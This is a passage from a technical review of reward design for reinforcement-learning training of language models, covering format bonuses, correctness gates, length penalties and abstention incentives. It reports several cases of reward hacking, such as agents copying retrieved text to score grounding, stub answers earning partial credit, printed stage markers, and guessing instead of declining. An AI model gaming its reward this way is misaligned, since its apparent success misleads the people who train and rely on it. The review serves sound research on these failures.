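A designer can also apply both gates at once, so that only a correct, properly formatted answer earns any reward. Hu and colleagues' recipe does this with a strict parser and no bonus. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) applies both gates to an additional reward for resembling expert solutions. Only verified answers can earn it, and a correct number in the wrong structure earns nothing. This also saves computation, because the compute-heavy comparison with expert solutions runs only on responses that pass.

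### The values in published recipes

The AI company Mistral used the format-first rule for its first reasoning model. According to *Magistral* (2025), a response had to open with a think tag, contain exactly one pair of think tags, and put a mathematical answer in a box or a program in a labelled code block. A response that broke any of these rules scored 0, and its answer was not graded. A response that followed them all earned 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer was right. Mistral also used a small length penalty and a 0.1 bonus for keeping the problem, reasoning and answer in one language. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) used the same structure, with 0.1 for format and 1 for correctness.

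In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) mixed bonuses with penalties. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. The format score was 1 if the format was correct and −1 if it wasn't. The answer score was 2 for a right answer, −1.5 for a wrong one, and −2 for one that was missing or unreadable. They checked the answer only if the format was correct, so a malformed response should total −3 even if it contained the right answer.

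*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) trained models to call tools with a reward that simply added a format score to a correctness score. The format score was 1 if the response had the required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness score ranged from −3 to 3, with partial credit for tool names, parameter names and parameter values. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) later reused this structure for a model on the scale of a hundred billion parameters.

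*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) used the harshest of these rules, giving badly formatted responses a reward of −2. Other responses received an answer score between 0 and 1, multiplied by a length factor in the same range.

| Recipe | Right, formatted | Right, unformatted | Wrong, formatted | Wrong, unformatted | Equivalent *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
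| *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| *Magistral*, without length and language terms | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Qian and colleagues | 4 | 3 | −2 | −3 | 0.17 |
| Xie and colleagues | 3 | −3 | −0.5 | −3 | 0.71 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, for R1-Zero | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

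The last column puts the recipes on one scale by dividing the reward a wrong answer gains from correct formatting by the reward a formatted answer gains from being right. Recipes for agents often use much smaller format terms. *MAGE* (2026) gives 10 for success and −10 for failure and subtracts 0.5 for invalid actions, which is equivalent to a *w* of 0.5/20, or 0.025.

Xie and colleagues' model went from solving 2% of the seven-person puzzles to solving 80% after training, even though their reward values could have favored stubs at the start. With *w* at 0.71, a stub receives more reward than an honest attempt unless the solve rate exceeds 0.71 times the share of attempts that miss the format. At a 2% solve rate, stubs would have received more reward if even 3% of attempts were malformed.

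One likely reason is that they kept tightening the format check as the model found ways around it, until it required genuine reasoning between the tags and was harder to pass with a stub. They also started from an instruction-tuned model, and a format term stops having any effect once nearly every response complies. Zeng and colleagues used a penalty of similar size for unboxed answers, and it wrecked the training of a base model that often missed the format.

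Xie and colleagues did not test other reward values, so a smaller format score might have worked as well. They also found that a strict format can clash with a model's habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept writing Python blocks that broke their rules, even when penalised, and they chose a different model.

Copying Mistral's bonus of 0.1 is riskier without two other choices Mistral made. First, its version of GRPO subtracts the group average but then normalises over a larger batch instead of dividing by the group's standard deviation, so the bonus stays small in a group where every answer is wrong. Second, Mistral removed mathematics problems that its models never solved in 16 attempts, along with the easiest ones and any with unreliable answers, which reduced 501,000 usable problems to 38,000. All-wrong groups should therefore have been less common than in an unfiltered set.

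### Verma's search agent

The fullest account of an added reward going wrong is Verma's description of a question-answering search agent with 4 billion parameters. Rewarding correct answers alone had left its performance on a plateau, so Verma added four terms for good search behaviour:

| Term | What it measured | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Word overlap between the answer and the reference, from 0 to 1 | Added |
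| Grounding | Overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages | Added |
| Cost | Number of tool calls | Subtracted |
| Redundancy | Similar or repeated queries | Subtracted |
| Action validity | Malformed tool calls | Subtracted |

The reward was a weighted sum of all five terms, so an agent could receive the grounding reward and avoid the penalties without answering correctly. The last term is the closest to a format term.

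Exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference, averaged about 26.8% on held-out questions at step 500. By step 1,000 it had fallen to about 19.9%, while the training score was near 0.50 and grounding had reached about 88%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when responses grew until they hit the length limit. Verma suspected the limit was the cause and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

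Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but in these figures accuracy had dropped well before then. Verma also writes that the agent had learned to "search a lot", but the timeline records about one query per question at step 1,000. One query fits the reward better because it keeps the cost low and makes repetition impossible, and the agent can raise its grounding score by taking words from whatever passage comes back.

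Verma concluded that changing the weights would only move the problem, and that the additional terms should depend on correctness. The new reward was

*R* = F1 + *g* × (grounding − cost − redundancy − action penalty)

where each term in the bracket has its own weight and *g* is the gate:

*g* = F1 × σ(F1), with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

| F1 | Gate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 |
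| 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 0.731 |

Suppose one answer has an F1 of 0 and gets 0.4 from the other reward terms, and another has an F1 of 0.3 and gets nothing from them. Under a plain sum, the wrong answer scores higher, 0.4 to 0.3. With the gate, the wrong answer scores 0 and the partly right one still scores 0.3.

A smooth gate has an advantage over a simple yes-or-no rule because it lets a partly right answer earn part of the credit for good searching. Verma prefers the smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that does not matter for GRPO, which never differentiates the reward. The σ in the formula only rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1, so multiplying by F1 alone would produce a similar gate.

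The formula also has a weakness, because its gate applies to the penalties as well as the grounding reward. An agent whose answer has an F1 of 0 therefore receives no penalty for repeated queries or malformed calls. A designer who wants to penalize these in failed attempts should leave the penalties outside the gate.

Verma then removed or changed parts of the reward to see which mattered:

| Change | Result | State of the run |
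|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | Collapsed, with excessive tool calls | Stopped near step 600 |
| All terms added, no gate | Survived, but did worse and declined | Finished |
| Gate kept, Clip-Cov off | Survived, but progress was erratic | Finished |
| Gate with a fixed weight | The worst of these first four, in Verma's ranking | Finished |
| Grounding removed | Grounding seemed important | Ran out of memory near step 618 |
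| Cost penalty removed | No conclusion | Paused near step 250 |
| Redundancy penalty removed | No result | Not started |

Clip-Cov is a technique for keeping a model's outputs varied. In the second row, a run with an ungated sum did not collapse, so the missing gate can't be the whole cause of the original collapse. Verma accordingly credits the gate with improving learning rather than preventing collapse. The first row shows that the additional terms were useful too, since a run rewarded for F1 alone collapsed even though it had no other term to exploit. Verma lists no run without the action penalty, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of the term most like a format bonus.

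These results come from one practitioner's runs on one kind of agent, and the absolute scores are uncertain. Two later evaluations of the same final model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not resolved this difference, which is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. The fall is still useful evidence if the same evaluation produced both figures, but comparing runs that were evaluated differently would mean little.

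### A length reward that depends on correctness

Liu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in their mathematics runs. DeepSeek-R1-7B first earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, so a short wrong answer and a long correct one both earned 1. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers, which reduced the short wrong answer's reward to 0. A long correct answer still earned 1, and a short correct one still earned 2.

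| | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

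With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but over-length responses also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Both increases are expected, because the gate removes the reward for short wrong answers, so training does less to discourage long attempts at hard problems.

AIME also gave the most favourable result of the five tests. It has 30 problems, so a gain of 4.6 points is less than one and a half problems, though Liu and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts at each. Across all five tests, the gain was about 1.4 points with GDPO and close to zero with GRPO. The gate made the model's priorities more sensible, but its effect on overall accuracy was modest.

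An ungated reward did little harm in Liu and colleagues' programming experiments, where they added a reward of 1 for code that ran without errors, whether or not it passed the tests. With GRPO, the share of programs with errors on one benchmark, CodeContests, fell from 14.1% to 3.9%, and the average test pass rate over four benchmarks rose by about one percentage point. With GDPO, errors fell by a similar amount, but the average pass rate dropped by about 1.5 percentage points.

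This reward resembles the partial credit that led Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' model to write stubs, and it was five times as large. The results may differ because the main reward here was the fraction of tests passed, so a serious but imperfect program could earn more than one that merely ran. Liu and colleagues did not report whether any programs were stubs.

A gate needs some definition of success, which open-ended writing often lacks. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) instead gives a brevity bonus only to responses whose quality is above the group's average, and it never penalises a good response for being long. The bonus can therefore change the size of an advantage but not its sign, much as in Yan and colleagues' method.

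### A bonus with a gate and a ceiling

A gate stops wrong answers from earning a bonus, but a large bonus could still make a poor answer outrank a better one. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) also limited the size of the bonus when they trained a 9-billion-parameter search agent for tasks where a slightly different query could return very different results. They wanted the agent to keep searching, but simply rewarding every search would have encouraged pointless ones.

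A language model graded each answer *y* as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the accuracy reward was 0.9*y*. If *N* is the number of tool calls, the bonus for effort was

bonus = min(0.005 × *N*, 0.15) × 0.9*y*

The bonus stops growing after 30 calls and can add at most 15% to the accuracy reward. An answer graded 0 gets no bonus, however long the agent searched. An answer graded 0.5 earns 0.45 without the bonus and at most 0.52 with it, which is less than the 0.675 that an answer graded 0.75 earns without it. The same holds at every step of the scale, so extra searching can never make up for a worse answer.

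Unlike Verma, Nong and colleagues kept the penalties outside the gate, so failed attempts still received them. The penalty was 0.1 for a missing box or an invalid tool call, 0.2 for an unclosed reasoning block, and up to 0.5 for repetition. The drawback is that when every answer in a group is graded 0, the penalties alone determine the update, at full strength.

The trained agent scored 59.8% on the search benchmark XBench, up from 51.1% for the starting model. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 12.8% to 2.0%, and the share of valid answers rose from 87.6% to 99.88%. These results can't show whether the gate helped, because Nong and colleagues tested only changes to how much text the agent could keep in view. The runs they compared with and without a limit on old search results both used the gated bonus. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls, but the agent with the limit averaged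 54.9 calls per question at test time, so the bonus alone can't explain why it made so many.

### When the gate stays shut

If almost no answer is correct, a gate that depends on correctness makes the additional terms worth about 0 for nearly every rollout, and the cold start returns. Verma warns of the same problem with the smooth gate, which worked for the search agent because partly right answers opened it often enough.

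A gated format bonus needs even more than an occasional success. With GRPO, it changes the update only when a group contains both a formatted and an unformatted correct answer. If all the correct answers in the group are formatted, their rewards are 1.1 instead of 1, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Suppose half of the correct answers are formatted and each group has sixteen rollouts:

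| Solve rate | Groups in which a gated format bonus has any effect |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

The model therefore learns the format mostly from prompts it can already solve. That may be enough, since the format is usually the same for every prompt, but the training set has to include some easier prompts.

For a gate that stays shut, Verma suggests a supervised warm-up, a gradual move from easy to hard problems, and partial credit for correctness. Qian and colleagues' results support partial credit. When they replaced their detailed correctness score with an all-or-nothing one, overall accuracy on the Berkeley tool-calling benchmark fell from 46.2% to 36.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 44.1% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only 1.6 points. The detailed score gave partial credit for correct pieces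 of a tool call, which a stub is unlikely to contain.

### Withdrawing the bonus

The remaining option is to reward format early, when correct answers are rare, and stop once the model has learned it. Qian and colleagues tested something close to this. In one run, they changed the reward weights abruptly at step 30, about a quarter of the way through training, because the model had learned most of the format by then. They tripled the correctness score and halved the format reward rather than removing it. In another run, they shifted the weights gradually.

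| Schedule | Equivalent *w* | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, constant | 0.17 | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| More weight on format, constant | 0.5 | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Abrupt change at step 30 | 0.5, then 0.08 | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
| Gradual change | 1, falling to 0.33 | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that abrupt changes to *w* hurt and gradual ones help. The abrupt schedule came last for all three models, but it scored only about a point below the run that kept *w* at 0.5 throughout, so much of its shortfall may come from the first 30 steps.

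The gradual schedule is harder to interpret. According to the printed formula, it gave format more relative weight than the original reward did throughout training, yet it did better on two of the three models. The accompanying text says instead that the format reward returned to its original scale. Either way, the results do not show that less weight on format is always better. None of the figures comes with a measure of variation across repeated runs.

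The smallest model's losses were also concentrated in one skill. Under the abrupt schedule, its score for recognising that none of the available tools was relevant fell from 56.4% to 10.6%. Its score on one of the main tests of writing tool calls did not change, so a designer who looked only at well-formed calls would have missed the drop.

Under ordinary GRPO, gradually reducing a format bonus has little effect in groups where every answer is wrong until the bonus is very close to zero, because normalization cancels its size. A designer who wants to remove the bonus's effect on hard prompts should therefore set it to exactly zero at a planned step. After that, only a strict parser still rewards the format. With a lenient parser, the model may drift away from the format again.

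## Rewarding a response for finishing in time

A checker needs a finished response to grade. A rollout that hits the token limit usually ends in the middle of its reasoning, and an agent that runs out of steps may never submit its work. Developers need these limits because long rollouts use a lot of compute, so they have to decide what reward to give a rollout that is cut off.

The simplest choice is to score a cut-off response as a wrong answer. If other responses in the group are right, GRPO gives every token of the cut-off response a negative advantage, even if its argument was sound and only needed more tokens to finish. *DAPO* calls this reward noise, because the model gets the same signal for a long valid argument as for a mistaken one. But if the designer ignores cut-off responses, training does less to teach the model to finish within the limit.

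Suppose a group of eight has two right answers, two wrong answers and four cut-off rollouts. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The advantages then depend on how the designer treats the other four:

| Treatment of a cut-off rollout | Right (two) | Wrong but finished (two) | Cut off (four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 0, like a wrong answer | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Scores −0.5 | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 |
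| Scores −1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Scores 0 and counts in the average, but adds nothing to the update | +1.73 | −0.58 | none |
| Left out of the group entirely | +1 | −1 | none |

A penalty for running over works like a format bonus for finishing. The earlier threshold, *p*/(1 − *f*), is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 here, so a penalty of 1 makes wrong answers that finish more likely. In a group with no right answer, the size of the penalty cancels out, so even a tiny penalty teaches the model to finish with any answer.

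The last two rows differ in whether training still favours finishing. If cut-off rollouts still count in the average, it does, because the advantages of the finished ones add up to +2.31. In the expected update, the pressure to finish is multiplied by the share of rollouts that run over, so half of it remains in this example, but only a tenth would remain if one rollout in ten ran over. If the designer leaves cut-off rollouts out of the average as well, this pressure disappears.

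### A fixed penalty

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), which aims to shorten reasoning, uses the harshest penalty in the table. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an overlong response −1. This favours answering early. Suppose a model close to the limit could guess now and be right 10% of the time. If it continues, it has a 60% chance of finishing, and half of its finished answers are right. Continuing therefore produces a right answer 30% of the time, and would be the better choice if an overlong response earned 0. But with the penalty, the 40% chance of running over reduces the average reward for continuing to 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, compared with 0.1 for guessing.

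A fixed penalty can also favour longer responses, if wrong answers score just as badly. Microsoft used such a reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, as the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right, up to 25,600 tokens | 1 |
| Right, at the limit of 31,744 tokens | 0.5 |
| Wrong, very short | close to −1 |
| Wrong, 3,702 tokens or more | −0.5 |
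| No end marker | −0.5 |

Microsoft wanted the model to reason longer on problems it was getting wrong. Running into the limit is penalized no more than a wrong answer of 3,702 tokens, and less than a short wrong answer, so the reward gives the model little incentive to stop when it is uncertain of its answer.

After 90 training steps, the model's responses were about 1.5 times as long as before, on average across a range of reasoning tests. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 63.1% to 78.0%, but longer responses did not improve accuracy on calendar planning or three kinds of puzzle. Wrong answers lengthened faster than right ones during training, and the reward levelled off as more responses hit the limit.

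Microsoft attributes the increasing length of wrong answers to the reward. This can't be the full explanation, because the reward stops increasing with the length of a wrong answer at 3,702 tokens, about an eighth of the limit. The algorithm probably contributed too. Microsoft's version of GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each response, so a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an account of training a programming agent, identifies this averaging as a source of bias toward longer incorrect responses.

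*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to use tools safely and gives a fixed reward of −0.5 to any rollout that doesn't reach a proper stop within the token budget. A finished rollout gets a score from −1 to 1, based on weighted criteria for its tool calls, final response and helpfulness. If it meets a share *p* of the criteria by weight, it scores roughly 2*p* − 1, so it scores higher than an unfinished rollout only if *p* is above 25%. Empty final reasoning lowers the score by a further 0.6, which raises that threshold to 55%.

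Most finished rollouts should clear the lower threshold, so the rule usually favours finishing. But the criteria never apply to an unfinished rollout, so an agent that makes a harmful tool call and then runs out of tokens gets −0.5, whereas a finished rollout with the same call might have scored close to −1.

On Qwen3-8B, Loye and colleagues' method reduced the average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, but the score for ordinary tool calling also fell, from 83.7% to 79.5%. Their main ablations changed the criteria and kept the completeness rule, so we can't tell from them how much the rule contributed. A comparison method combined the same −0.5 penalty with a safety classifier. All three of its runs on GLM-4.7-Flash led to degenerate output, such as repeated text or missing tool calls, so the penalty alone evidently doesn't ensure a useful response.

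### A penalty that grows near the limit

A fixed penalty treats a response that is one token too long very differently from one that just fits. *DAPO* makes the change gradual. Its limit is 20,480 tokens, and the penalty starts at 16,384 and grows steadily from 0 to 1 over the remaining 4,096. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1 before the penalty, which gives these totals:

| Length | Right answer | Wrong answer or none |
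|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 tokens | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 tokens | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 tokens | 0 | −2 |

A right answer that comes late still gets a higher reward than a wrong answer that comes early. But a model that could answer before 16,384 tokens should continue to 18,432 only if the extra reasoning raises its chance of being right by more than 25 percentage points, and to the limit only if the increase is more than 50 points. The penalty therefore favours shorter reasoning near the limit and has no direct effect on responses that finish well before it.

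The DAPO team also tried overlong filtering, which removes cut-off rollouts from the update. They started from ordinary GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and added one technique at a time:

| Technique added | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 30% |
| Overlong filtering | 36% |
| More room for unlikely tokens to gain probability | 38% |
| Growing length penalty | 41% |
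| Equal weight for every token | 42% |
| Only groups with both right and wrong answers | 50% |

Filtering added six points, or about two AIME problems, averaged over 32 attempts at each, and the growing penalty added three. The gains depend on the order in which the team added the techniques, because each one acts on a system that already includes the earlier ones. If filtering stayed on when the team added the penalty, the penalty could affect only responses that finished within the last 4,096 tokens.

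An independent test in *VL Norm* (2025) was less favourable. The paper trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. It compared three versions of DAPO, one with filtering, one with the growing penalty, and one with neither. Filtering produced the longest responses and the penalty the shortest, but neither was effective at improving results.

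Different settings may explain part of the disagreement about the penalty. *VL Norm* used a limit of 3,072 tokens and a penalty zone of 2,048. If the zone lay inside the limit, as it does in DAPO, the penalty started at 1,024 tokens and covered two thirds of the available length, compared with a fifth in DAPO. A penalty that starts so early could easily discourage useful reasoning, and *VL Norm* concludes that the short responses limited exploration.

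Raising the limit is another option. When *VL Norm* raised it from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens, the best accuracy during training rose from 81.1% to 87.4% with GRPO's usual averaging. *VL Norm*'s proposed method leaves the reward unchanged and gives long responses less weight in the update because their contribution is noisier. This raised accuracy at the shorter limit to 84.7%, and to 91.3% when combined with DAPO's practice of keeping only groups with both right and wrong answers.

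A length penalty that applies at every length is riskier. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this risk in a recommendation model that reasons about a user's intent and then writes a search query. A response may be short because the intent is obvious, or because the model ignored the input and guessed a popular query. The penalty favors both. It briefly produced a model that gave direct answers with little visible reasoning, but as training continued, the reasoning disappeared faster than the model could learn to keep its queries tied to the input. The report concludes that brevity should count only if the query remains good, which makes query quality a gate on the length reward.

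### Cut-off rollouts in long agent tasks

Agents that search the web or edit software can reach a limit after dozens of actions, many of them sensible. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes training a web research agent with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The reward included no format bonus because supervised training had already taught the format. In early experiments, learning from every failed rollout made training unstable and could eventually make the policy collapse. The team therefore excluded some failures from the update, such as rollouts that hit the length limit without a final answer. The team gives no figures for how much this helped.

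The team compared three length limits. Average response length rose steadily during training with a limit of 64,000 tokens, stayed about level with 48,000 and fell with 32,000. The reward rose in all three runs and was highest with the longest limit. The team had used the 64,000-token model to choose the training problems, so some problems needed more tokens than the other two limits allowed.

They attribute the fall in length to the zero reward for attempts that reached the token limit. If the run excluded those attempts from the update, the fall could also have a simpler cause. Only solutions that fit within 32,000 tokens could earn a reward, so training reinforced the shorter ones. Excluding cut-off attempts therefore doesn't always lengthen responses, although it did in *VL Norm*'s experiment.

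Together AI went further than Alibaba's team, which described excluding only failures, when it trained DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter agent that fixes faults in software projects. Its "compact filtering" excludes every rollout that reaches the context limit, the step limit or a 20-minute time limit, even if the agent's changes pass all the tests. Together AI explains that an agent can fix a fault without realising it and then edit unrelated files, so rewarding the whole rollout would reinforce those edits too. With the filter, an agent can earn a reward only by deliberately submitting its work, which should encourage it to test its changes first.

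In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. In a run with the filter on, responses at each step became shorter while the number of steps rose. Together AI credits the filter for this too, but the evidence is a single run, with no matching run without the filter. The agent's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults, rose from 23% to 42% over 200 training steps, but that gain reflects the whole training recipe. A drawback of the filter is that an agent that regularly runs out of steps gets no direct penalty for it.

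### Credit for stages completed

Under an all-or-nothing reward, a program that fails at its last step earns the same as one that fails at its first. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) gave partial credit for the stages in between. Their agent, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote programs for data-science competitions. The reward started at −10 for a program that failed completely and rose by 0.1 for each stage a program reached, such as importing libraries, loading the data, building a model, training it and running it on the test data. A valid submission earned its actual competition score, generally between −1 and 1.

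The scoring software detected each stage by a line of text, such as "loaded data", in the program's output. A separate, frozen copy of the original model inserted the commands that print these lines. If the agent had inserted them, it could have learned to print "loaded data" without loading anything. This separation may not close the loophole completely, because a scorer that searches all of the output would also accept a matching line printed by the agent's own code. Random marker text that the agent never sees would be harder to imitate.

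In the three tasks that Yang and colleagues show, average scores rose faster with stage credit and levelled off sooner. Runs without it more often failed to produce any valid program. But they used only tasks on which the untrained model could produce at least one valid program in 128 attempts, so the results don't show that stage credit can help a model that can't yet produce a valid program in that many attempts.

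The stage credit is too small to make an unfinished program attractive. A program that earned the marker for each of the five stages and then failed would still get about −9.5, far less than a poor but valid submission. The penalty of 10 is a bigger concern, because even a small risk of failure greatly lowers the average reward. For example, a simple program that scores 0.64 when it succeeds and fails 5% of the time would average about 0.1. A better program that scores 0.9 would have to fail less than about 7% of the time to beat that. A model that fails more often than this when it attempts something ambitious will learn to write simple programs.

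Yang and colleagues did see their agent settle on weak solutions, but they identified a different cause. Many copies of the agent ran at once, and the model learned from each result as it arrived. In the time a one-minute program takes to return one result, a one-second program can return sixty. Fast programs therefore had more influence on training, and slow ones were more likely to hit the time limit. Together, these effects favored finishing early even though the reward had no term for finishing. On one task, the agent settled on a simple statistical model that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs did better.

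They fixed this by multiplying each update by the program's running time, which cancels the advantage of returning results more often. The agent then found slower and better methods, though its average running time still tended to fall during training.

### A bonus for continuing

Some tasks need an agent to keep going, because an early answer would rest on too little evidence. Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026), in *I2C-GRPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to investigate alerts from network security software. At each step the agent either asks a question about the evidence or proposes a verdict, malicious or benign. The reward for a step has three parts:

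- up to 1 for addressing important findings on a checklist that other models prepared
- 0.2 for asking a question
- 0.05 for following the format

The reward doesn't depend on whether a verdict is right, and it gives no credit for stopping. A verdict can still earn checklist credit, but to earn as much as a question, it has to cover 20% more of the checklist's total weight than the question does. With ten findings on the list, the most important one carries 26% of the weight, so a verdict that covers it earns more than a question that covers nothing.

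The agent learned from single decisions at recorded points in old investigations, so it could earn the bonus at most once per rollout, unlike an agent that earns a bonus for each tool call. During evaluation, it ran full investigations with no step limit. Each investigation ended when a second agent, which Zloof and colleagues had not trained, accepted the verdict.

They tested the agent on five sets of alerts and also trained versions without some of the rewards. Two of the sets contained denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic, and infiltration, in which an attacker gets inside the network. F1 here combines the share of malicious alerts the agent caught with the share of its alarms that were right:

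| Version | Denial of service: steps | F1 | False alarms | Infiltration: steps | F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.97 | 0.236 | 60.1% | 2.20 | 0.175 | 47.9% |
| Verdict in one step | 1.00 | 0.663 | 9.5% | 1.00 | 0.515 | 6.4% |
| All three rewards | 3.70 | 0.869 | 3.2% | 3.90 | 0.731 | 3.4% |
| No question bonus | 3.10 | 0.769 | 10.1% | 3.20 | 0.610 | 8.0% |
| No checklist reward | 4.47 | 0.308 | 43.9% | 4.67 | 0.244 | 37.9% |

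The full investigation did better than a one-step verdict on all five sets. On the infiltration set, it raised the share of malicious alerts caught from 43.5% to 65.5%. The one-step version had neither the questions nor the second agent, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Removing the question bonus is a more direct test. Without it, investigations became shorter and false alarms more common on all five sets. On the denial-of-service alerts, the agent caught slightly more attacks without the bonus (87.5% against 86.3%) but raised about three times as many false alarms. The extra questions seem to have mainly helped it recognise harmless traffic. This could matter even more in practice, where malicious alerts can be much rarer than the 20% in these tests.

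Removing the checklist reward left only the question and format bonuses. The agent then ran the longest investigations of any version, but its verdicts were only slightly better than the untrained model's. The question bonus was useful only when another reward encouraged good questions. Zloof and colleagues tried only one size of bonus, so a smaller one might have worked just as well. The step counts may also understate the work, because investigations that ended in an unreadable verdict were restarted, and Zloof and colleagues had no separate restart rates for each version.

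## Rewarding an answer or allowing the model to decline

A response can finish within the length limit without answering the question. When a model doesn't know the answer, it can guess, write something vague or say "I don't know". Training reinforces whichever gets the most reward, and a bonus for answering makes declining less rewarding by comparison.

### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −*k*. Any answer also earns the bonus *c*, and an abstention earns *u*. If the model's answer has a chance *q* of being right, answering earns on average

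*q* − *k*(1 − *q*) + *c* = *q*(1 + *k*) − *k* + *c*

Answering pays when this is more than *u*, which means

*q* > (*u* + *k* − *c*)/(1 + *k*)

| Penalty for a wrong answer, *k* | Answering bonus, *c* | Reward for declining, *u* | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | no minimum |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 40% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
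| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 70% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any positive bonus for answering makes guessing earn more reward than declining, even when the guess has no chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 and no bonus, answering earns more than declining only when the model is over 50% likely to be right. A bonus of 0.2 lowers that threshold to 40%.

As with format, a bonus for answering has the same effect as an equal penalty for declining. Experiments that penalise abstention therefore also test an answering bonus, although they aren't described that way.

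A designer can also start from the confidence required. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. That gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. (For 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

### Guessing under a plain outcome reward

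A plain outcome reward favours guessing even without a bonus. Kalai and colleagues proved that when a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, declining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

Training on such rewards can remove a model's existing tendency to decline. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, wrote mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models refused these problems by more than 80%. Making such problems 10% of the training data largely restored refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This remedy needs no separate reward for abstention, because declining is the right answer to an unanswerable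 problem. But recognising that a question lacks necessary information is a different skill from recognising that it is too hard.

A warning in the prompt may not be enough to stop models from answering when they are unsure. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points and that "I don't know" would lose none. At the 100-point penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% confident. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, yet got more than 10% of their answers wrong. They included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, which newer models have since overtaken.

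Other instructions have worked better. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied right answers that models reached by guessing, numerical search or other shortcuts in place of the reasoning a problem was meant to test. Their automatic judge put between 8.2% and 44.1% of each model's right answers in this category. An instruction that discouraged shortcuts and allowed the model to decline had these effects on hard mathematics problems:

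| | Usual prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50.6% | 37.3% |
| Right answers without a shortcut | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Declined | 0% | 27.3% |

The instruction reduced right answers by 13.3 points, of which 7.3 came from shortcuts (lucky or poorly supported answers) and 6 from proper solutions. Ren and colleagues did not test whether answer-only rewards had caused the shortcuts, and their judge agreed with human experts only about 75% of the time.

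### Changing the reward for declining

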